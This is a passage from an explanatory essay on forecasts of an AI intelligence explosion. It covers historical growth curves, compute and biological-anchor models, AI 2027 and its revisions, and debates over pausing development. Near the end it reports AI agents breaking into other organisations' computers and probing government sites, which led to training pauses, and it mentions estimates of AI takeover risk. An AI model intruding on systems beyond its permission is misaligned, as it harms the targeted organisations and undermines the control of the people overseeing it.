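In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly that an explosion is not already under way. He contrasts rapidly rising benchmark scores with OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as roughly flat. If he is right, benchmarks overstate how much each new model adds to research, and scores could accelerate without making the feedback loop much stronger. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an explosion.

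Cunningham and colleagues found a much narrower gap, 9 per cent per ECI point against a threshold of 15 per cent, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach it. But the 9 per cent is based on self-reports by Anthropic's engineers. With the smaller gains in METR's survey, the loop is about four to seven times too weak. So most of the difference between Naam's estimate and the economists' could come from whether they start from engineers' impressions or research output.

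METR's findings at Anthropic give a third, rough estimate. They suggest that AI makes overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast. If half of the earlier progress came from training compute that AI did not speed up, AI would have to make research itself about 2.1 times as fast to have that effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 ECI points apart, so a speedup of 1.7 to 2.1 times averages about 3 to 5 per cent per point, which would make the loop three to five times too weak. This gap is closer to Naam's than to the economists'. But the average and the threshold are as uncertain here as in the economists' calculation.

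### A doubled pace and a self-sustaining one

A company can double its pace of research once without accelerating further. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to double every 12 months and AI has cut that to 6. A thousandfold gain now takes 5 years instead of 10, but progress is accelerating by itself only if the next doublings take less than 6 months without extra people or chips.

Anthropic's record cannot yet show whether this is happening, because the company kept hiring and buying compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. If it had stayed fixed, progress could have slowed even with the same models helping the same researchers.

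METR nevertheless sees a significant risk that further progress will bring faster acceleration, because it found neither strong diminishing returns nor a clear bottleneck. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after reading its report. The next year of data from Anthropic should be more informative than the last. If AI gave the company a one-time boost, its pace should settle at about twice the old rate. If the feedback loop is getting stronger, the pace should rise again, by more than growth in staff and chips can explain.

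## Dates drawn from long historical trends

Anthropic's record covers only a few years. Other forecasters have fitted curves to thousands of years of human history. The most famous of those curves reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

### The population curve

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They argued that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because animals compete for food, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found a formula that matched them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

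population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until November 2026)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left, which produces a finite-time singularity.

The fit gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, which covers the scatter in the data but not the chance that growth would stop following the formula. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Each error is between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the predictions improve mostly because the date is closer. The exact day was partly a joke. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, it was von Foerster's 115th birthday.

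| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

Von Foerster's formula predicted population well for more than thirty years after its publication. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes a historian who says that for a time it was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still slightly ahead of the formula's prediction at the halfway point in 1994, but then fell far behind.

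The change was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. By 1980 the population was growing by 1.8 per cent a year, below the 2.1 per cent implied by the formula, although it was still 12 per cent above the curve. Anyone checking only the size of the population would have missed the change for another decade or more.

Population growth slowed because families had fewer children as child mortality fell, contraception spread and people moved to cities. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate, and discussed heavy taxes on large families as one way to do it. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports, mostly because people chose smaller families. The United Nations expects population to peak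 at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's paper had no economic explanation for the curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one with two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Before modern times, better technology also led to more people instead of richer ones, because population grew until food was scarce again. Together these give

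growth rate of population = constant × population,

which is almost exactly von Foerster's formula. In Kremer's data, which start a million years ago, each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year.

His account also explains why the loop broke. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improved faster than that, incomes began to rise. Richer families have more surviving children when incomes are low, but fewer when incomes are high. The loop therefore weakened because it had made people richer, well before they ran out of food or space.

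Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster once they were isolated.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
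| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | None left |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmanians had neither boomerangs nor polished stone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The four regions that still had people would fall in this order by chance 1 time in 24. The regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so the test supports the loop but doesn't show how strong it was.

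### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), describes accelerating history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last, rather than as a smooth curve. Hanson fitted these periods to estimates of world output over two million years and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

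| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous mode | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size, not output) | 34 million years | | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 2020 |

If the next growth mode brought a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

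He dated the next mode by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode had. The date depended on which earlier mode he used and how he counted the doublings. One method gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. A simpler version of the model, which added four exponential curves, gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Three of these ten dates had already passed when he published them.

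Hanson also tested the method by fitting his preferred model only to data up to 1900. The doubling time for industry barely changed, from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but the date when industry would dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates. A doubling every 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 per cent a year. Hanson expected the world to approach that rate gradually, but growth stayed far below it between 2000 and 2019, when output took 19 years to double.

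### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a single curve, fitted to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate is roughly proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent and shortens the next doubling time by about a third. Shocks such as plagues or bursts of invention change output and therefore all later growth.

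He fitted the model to the data and ran 10,000 simulated histories from 2019. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The range allows for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. Chance matters much more over longer periods. In simulations that began in 10,000 BC, one economy reached infinite output before 3000 BC, and others had not reached it by AD 5000.

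Roodman also checked how well output in each period matched what his model predicted from earlier data. When he used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high given the earlier data, and all four observations since 1990 were unusually low. A model with the right structure should not err in the same direction so many times in a row.

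The years since 2019 have added to the doubts. On a smooth curve of this kind,

growth rate = 1 ÷ (0.55 × years left).

If world output were on a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, it should be growing by about 9 per cent a year with 20 years left, but it is growing by roughly 3 per cent. The curve has 3 per cent growth about 61 years before infinity. It also requires the growth rate to be rising, which it has not been. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* shows that the time world output took to double fell from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, then rose to more than 20.

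Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because innovations take time to spread, but he thinks growth could still be enormous. When he added natural resources to a related model, the economy took off, used up the resources and collapsed. He takes the results as a sign that human growth is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. Using the model this way is more defensible than using it to support the date 2047.

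### Dates tied to computing

The best-known dates for machine intelligence came from people thinking about computers rather than world output. In the 1965 paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He based this on his judgement about research rather than on a fitted curve. No machine met his definition by the end of the century, but he also suggested that the machine might be a large artificial neural network, as today's leading systems are.

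In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined a group of machines with the combined ability of the world's computer scientists. If the group took four years to double its own speed, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, its speed would become infinite after eight years. Solomonoff called this the infinity point. The calculation gives a length of time rather than a date, and the eight years have not begun, because AI cannot yet replace computer scientists.

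In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he also considered enhanced human brains and links between people and machines. The thirty years ended in 2023 without an AI that was better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his wider range has about four years left.

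In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. He extrapolated the falling price of computation and calculated that in the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, one year's purchases would supply a billion times that amount. He chose 2045 based on this quantity of machine intelligence, so a feedback loop could reach its limits earlier or later.

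Hanson reports that in the late 1990s Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a desktop computer to match the raw computing power of a human brain in about the mid-2020s, when computers might start to replace most human labour. That date has arrived, and computers have not replaced most labour. Whether the hardware forecast came true depends on how much computation a brain performs. The levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered for brain emulation differ ten-millionfold in the computing power they need.

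### Farming, industry and software

Hanson's analogy with past revolutions would be stronger if there were more of them. He has only two transitions between economic modes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, plus the comparison with animal brains. Farming may count as more than one case, because radiocarbon studies collected in Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long critique of these models, suggest that growth accelerated separately in several regions as they took up farming. The Industrial Revolution counts only once, because it began in one country and spread to the rest of the world.

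The studies also share much of their evidence. Kremer and Hanson both used the population figures of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of ancient output depend heavily on estimates of population. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. Asterisk's *GDP* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who called one widely used set of figures for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

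Even if the population figures are roughly right, they do not show steady acceleration. In Kremer's table, the population was between 50 and 100 million from 1000 to 500 BC and grew by about 0.14 per cent a year. In the first thousand years AD it was at least 170 million, but growth averaged only 0.04 per cent a year. Kremer can attribute some of the slow periods to wars and plagues, and the long-run rise in growth is real. But a few sudden accelerations fit the figures about as naturally as a single smooth one.

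In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel mainly tests, and rejects, the hypothesis that the economy's growth rate was proportional to output. Roodman replies that a singularity doesn't require strict proportionality, because it also occurs if the growth rate is proportional to output raised to any power above zero. He is right about the mathematics, but the date depends heavily on that exponent. An economy now growing at 3 per cent a year would reach infinite output in 33 years if the exponent is 1, 61 years if it is 0.55, and 333 years if it is 0.1. Roodman also concedes that growth may have come in episodes, all of which could be over, and that the data are so bad that elaborate statistics may add little to an informal debate.

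The historical loop also had stronger feedback than the software loop. Kremer suggests that land accounted for no more than about a third of output. At one third, population could grow eightfold before crowding cancelled out a doubling of technology, so each doubling could support eight times as many potential inventors. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency supports only twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The population loop would therefore have accelerated if *r*, the returns to research, was above one third, whereas software on a fixed number of chips accelerates only if *r* is above 1. This makes the acceleration of human history weak evidence that software will accelerate too.

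Other differences favour the software loop. Children take decades to become inventors, while a company can copy an AI as soon as training ends. Parents had fewer children as incomes rose, but AI companies usually buy more chips as their revenue rises. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes how AI that replaced workers could restore a loop like the old one, because the economy could again turn extra output into extra labour. When that might happen depends on progress in AI, and two thousand years of population growth provide almost no evidence about that progress.

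### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in recent economic data that such a loop had begun. He built a growth model in which information technology can set off a singularity if it substitutes easily enough for other inputs. In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant, because the economy relies increasingly on the input that is improving.

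The change is slow at first. With an elasticity of 1.25, ten times as much effective capital raises capital's income relative to labour's by only 58 per cent. If capital began with a third of all income, its share would rise to 44 per cent.

The model makes predictions that economists can check while output is still growing normally. For example, productivity growth should speed up, and capital's share of income should move towards 100 per cent. Nordhaus listed six predictions in a 2015 version of the paper. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the best estimates pointed in the wrong direction for four of them, including productivity growth, which was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the published version, concludes from the tests that a singularity would come no earlier than 2100.

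The failed predictions are good evidence that computers had not set off explosive growth by the late 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about 2100, because that date comes from extending trends that predate the recent advances in AI. The indicators also cover the whole economy, so an acceleration confined to AI research could be well advanced before it showed up in them.

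## Dates drawn from models of AI progress

Forecasters who don't want to wait for signs in the whole economy model AI research directly. Most of their models reach a date in four steps:

1. Choose a milestone, such as an AI that can take over all of AI research.
2. Estimate what the milestone requires, in a quantity that people can measure. This might be the compute needed to train such an AI, or the length of the tasks it could complete.
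3. Project that quantity forward from its recent trend until it meets the requirement.
4. Add feedback, so that better AI speeds up the trend.

The second and fourth steps depend most on judgement, because nobody has yet seen an AI reach the milestone.

### Anchors from biology

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) used biology to estimate how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest starting point, or anchor, was the computation that one human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Her highest was all the computation in the nervous systems of our animal ancestors, about 10^41. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were for training artificial neural networks about as powerful as a brain.

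She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her median date was about 2050. The model kept these rates the same however capable AI became, so it had no feedback loop.

Of Cotra's assumptions, the one about algorithms has proved the least accurate. She assumed that the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, which is a gain of 26 to 41 per cent a year. Recent estimates centre on about threefold a year. Suppose the milestone needs a million times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far. On Cotra's trends, the wait is about 15 years. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, to threefold a year, shortens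 it to 8 years.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and AI progress was still surprising her four years later. In January 2026 she published predictions for that year, and about a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

Tom Davidson added the missing feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI can do some cognitive tasks before it has enough training to do all of them. Each task it takes over adds to the labour available for research on chips and software, and raises the output that companies can invest in more compute. His median estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

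That span depends heavily on how much more training AI needs for the last tasks than for the first fifth of them. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years without feedback, while a 100-fold gap takes two. Nobody could measure the gap directly in 2023, so Davidson guessed it from evidence such as how abilities vary with brain size among animals.

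### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. An intelligence explosion then passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028 at publication. The summary suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, with about one future in five going faster.

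A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects restated the core of the argument. AI could plausibly automate research engineering within a few years, and people working without its help might then need about five more years to build AI that automates the rest of AI research. If the automated engineers made research five times as fast, those five years would shrink to one. The scenario's dates therefore depend as much on how much automated coding speeds up research as on when coding is automated.

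Forecasters who worked on the project disagreed about the first date too. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario placed the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it somewhat later, because growth in training compute and research staff would probably slow.

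The 65 per cent figure averages very different things. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's measured speed-up of work was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted for that point. Someone replying on the same page noted that the leading companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. By July the estimated overall pace had risen to about 75 per cent.

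### How the dates moved

By then, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. The group said a major reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the new dates as about 2030 for Kokotajlo's forecast and 2034 for superintelligence.

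The next two updates moved the dates earlier again. The table gives each forecaster's median for the automated coder.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New evidence from coding speed and revenue |

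AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two easily tested revisions by Kokotajlo behind the April change. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. At 2,000 working hours a year, a three-year horizon was nearly 14 doublings away and a one-year horizon was 12. If the doubling time stays constant, AI reaches the required horizon in early 2032 under the old values and at the end of 2029 under the new ones. About three quarters of the change comes from the shorter doubling time.

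Kokotajlo's median was earlier than both dates because he expected the doublings to speed up. If the first takes four months and each one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the horizon reaches one year in April 2028 and becomes infinite in March 2029. Someone could object that these dates depend mostly on the assumed speed-up, which is hard to check from the first few doublings.

### Coding speed as a measure

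The group shared some of these doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed to reach that milestone. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of the companies' software engineers.

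The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, uplift is 2, and the part that AI adds is 1. Assume that the added part doubles at regular intervals. Then

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

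The other two values in the table below also come from the August update. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. The group's full model has a median requirement of 32.

| Doubling time | Automated coder needs an uplift of 20 | Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | November 2027 | January 2028 |
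| 5 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |

All four dates fall within ten months. The doubling time matters more than the requirement, because each extra doubling of the requirement adds only a few months. The estimate of current uplift matters more than either. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for uplift in 2026, based on a METR experiment with programmers. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2, with his other two numbers unchanged, moves the forecast from May 2028 to spring 2030. Starting from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported moves it to September 2027. Forecasters could therefore narrow the range most by measuring more accurately how much AI helps programmers today.

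The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. Their individual forecasts remained very wide, with Lifland's 80 per cent range running from June 2027 to October 2070 and Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. In the August model, a company also had to train a new model before it could benefit from better software, a change that made very fast explosions less common in the simulations.

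### The revision after METR's report

METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and this led to a much larger revision within weeks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

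All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the researcher has moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, his median for the automated coder was January 2030. The researcher is a harder milestone than the coder, so the revision is bigger than the dates alone suggest.

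They reached the new dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
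| Davidson's newer toy model, if software can accelerate alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods use METR's report or Anthropic's own data, often both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. An error in how Anthropic measures its models would shift the dates in several rows. The rows that extend Anthropic's trends depend on the shape of the curve. For the share of research that Claude leads, a straight line through the figures for February and August 2026 (under 1 per cent and 26 per cent) reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, but an S-shaped curve through the same figures passes 95 per cent in about March 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, falls between these, with nearly full automation plausible by the end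 of 2027.

The last row needs the most caution. The observed speed-up was very unlikely under the model, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as to update it. Keeping only the few simulations that match may select those that are fast for the wrong reasons. Lifland and his co-authors tested this partly by also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates became later. Simulations that reached 1.7 in November had usually grown faster since May than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the flaw in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

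They also compared the speed-up with their original scenario, AI 2027, and found that reality is five months ahead by this measure. In August they had judged overall progress to be only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the overall comparison averages many kinds of progress, while the newer one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. The newer finding matters more for forecasting an intelligence explosion, but it comes from a single company.

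Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He notes that past observations are noisy and that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can shift the predicted dates a lot. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028.

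### Targets, extrapolations and judgement

Several other dates fall within the same two years. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cast doubt on that date. Anthropic's models were still mostly assisting researchers in autumn 2026, so the company would need very rapid progress to meet it.

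OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal rather than a forecast, but it shows what the company is planning for. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI research. They wrote that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026).

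Extending METR's trend gives a similar date. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that AI would have a horizon of about six months in early 2028 if the pace of early 2026 continued. It predicted that the pace would slow before then, and that a six-month horizon would probably let companies double the speed of their research. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company gained much of that speed more than a year earlier, with models that had far shorter measured horizons.

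Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his forecast without a formal model. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. This is close to the low end of the AI Futures range for 2027, though superintelligence is a more demanding threshold than AI that can do all white-collar work.

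His main precedent is mathematics, where he argued in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026 that AI had produced more advances in October than people had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects machine learning could follow. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but it also attracts far more money and attention. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years, and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

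The precedent in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can overtake specialists quickly once it becomes good enough. By late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line, but no comparable program can check whether a new training method will still work in a model a thousand times larger. Machine learning could still follow mathematics, but later, because its progress depends on compute and slow experiments.

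Christiano puts little weight on exact numbers. He said in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could give a probability of an AI takeover, so any figure was somebody's subjective opinion.

### The case against the models

Critics argue that these models extend the wrong trend. If AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early, and the error will grow each year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds such a growing gap in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied.

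This objection is serious and testable. If Naam is right, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks should keep widening through 2027. His evidence includes very little from Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, so he and METR could both be right, but about different companies.

AI Futures' newer measures, coding uplift and revenue, depend less on benchmarks, since customers pay for useful work. But the uplift figures come largely from staff impressions, and Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

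The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI found that several kinds of accelerating curve fitted the separate capability measures it studied about equally well, so it could not settle on a precise growth rate. The AI Futures forecasts moved several years later and then several years earlier within twelve months. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but shifts this large suggest that a median from any one month is a weak guide to planning.

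FutureSearch raises a more practical objection, quoting the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When asked what was holding back coding agents, he replied, "Actually making it work." Each remaining failure may be easy to fix, but there could be a great many, and trends in average scores don't show how many are left. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a long delay of this kind.

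### "Without a deliberate slowdown"

The AI Futures dates are conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that somebody decides to stop. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. Two people could agree about the technology and still give dates years apart because they expect different decisions about slowing down.

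Companies paused some training in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. But by late November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Pauses of a few weeks are shorter than the uncertainty in any of the forecasts, so they hardly affect the dates.

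Those who want a longer delay mostly tie it to conditions rather than a number of months. Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue its intended goals. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*: "I think they should stop that right now." He prefers to stop early because if a company paused mid-explosion, its superintelligence might be stolen, and the thief would not have to pause.

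Pausing only algorithmic progress would delay a superhuman AI researcher by less than the length of the pause, because the supply of chips would keep growing. Suppose such a researcher requires a thousand times today's effective compute, and that each year the chip supply grows 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. A company would reach that level in 3 years without a pause, and in about 3.5 years if it stopped improving its algorithms for the first year. The delay could be longer if AI had begun to speed up algorithmic research by the time of the pause, since the pause would also postpone that speed-up.

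In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed milder measures: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim. Any agreement on pace needs a way to measure it. In November, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, and published how the perplexity of its own models had changed over time. Companies could compare perplexity without revealing how they had lowered it.

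Some people who could prevent such an agreement have opposed it. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A slowdown by some companies would still delay the leader. But if a rival six months behind did not slow down, a pause longer than six months would mostly change which company got there first.

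AI development can also slow without anyone choosing to slow it. According to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), several banks expect AI spending to rise more slowly in 2027 than in 2026, and a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices could reduce it further. Chips already on order would still arrive for some time, so a fall in spending would have little effect on predicted dates in 2027 and a larger effect on those in 2029 and later.

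## Dates given by expert surveys and forecasting platforms

The AI Futures dates come from a handful of forecasters. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed much larger groups of AI researchers about similar milestones since 2016, and the researchers' dates are much later. In its latest survey, published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042.

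### Four surveys of AI researchers

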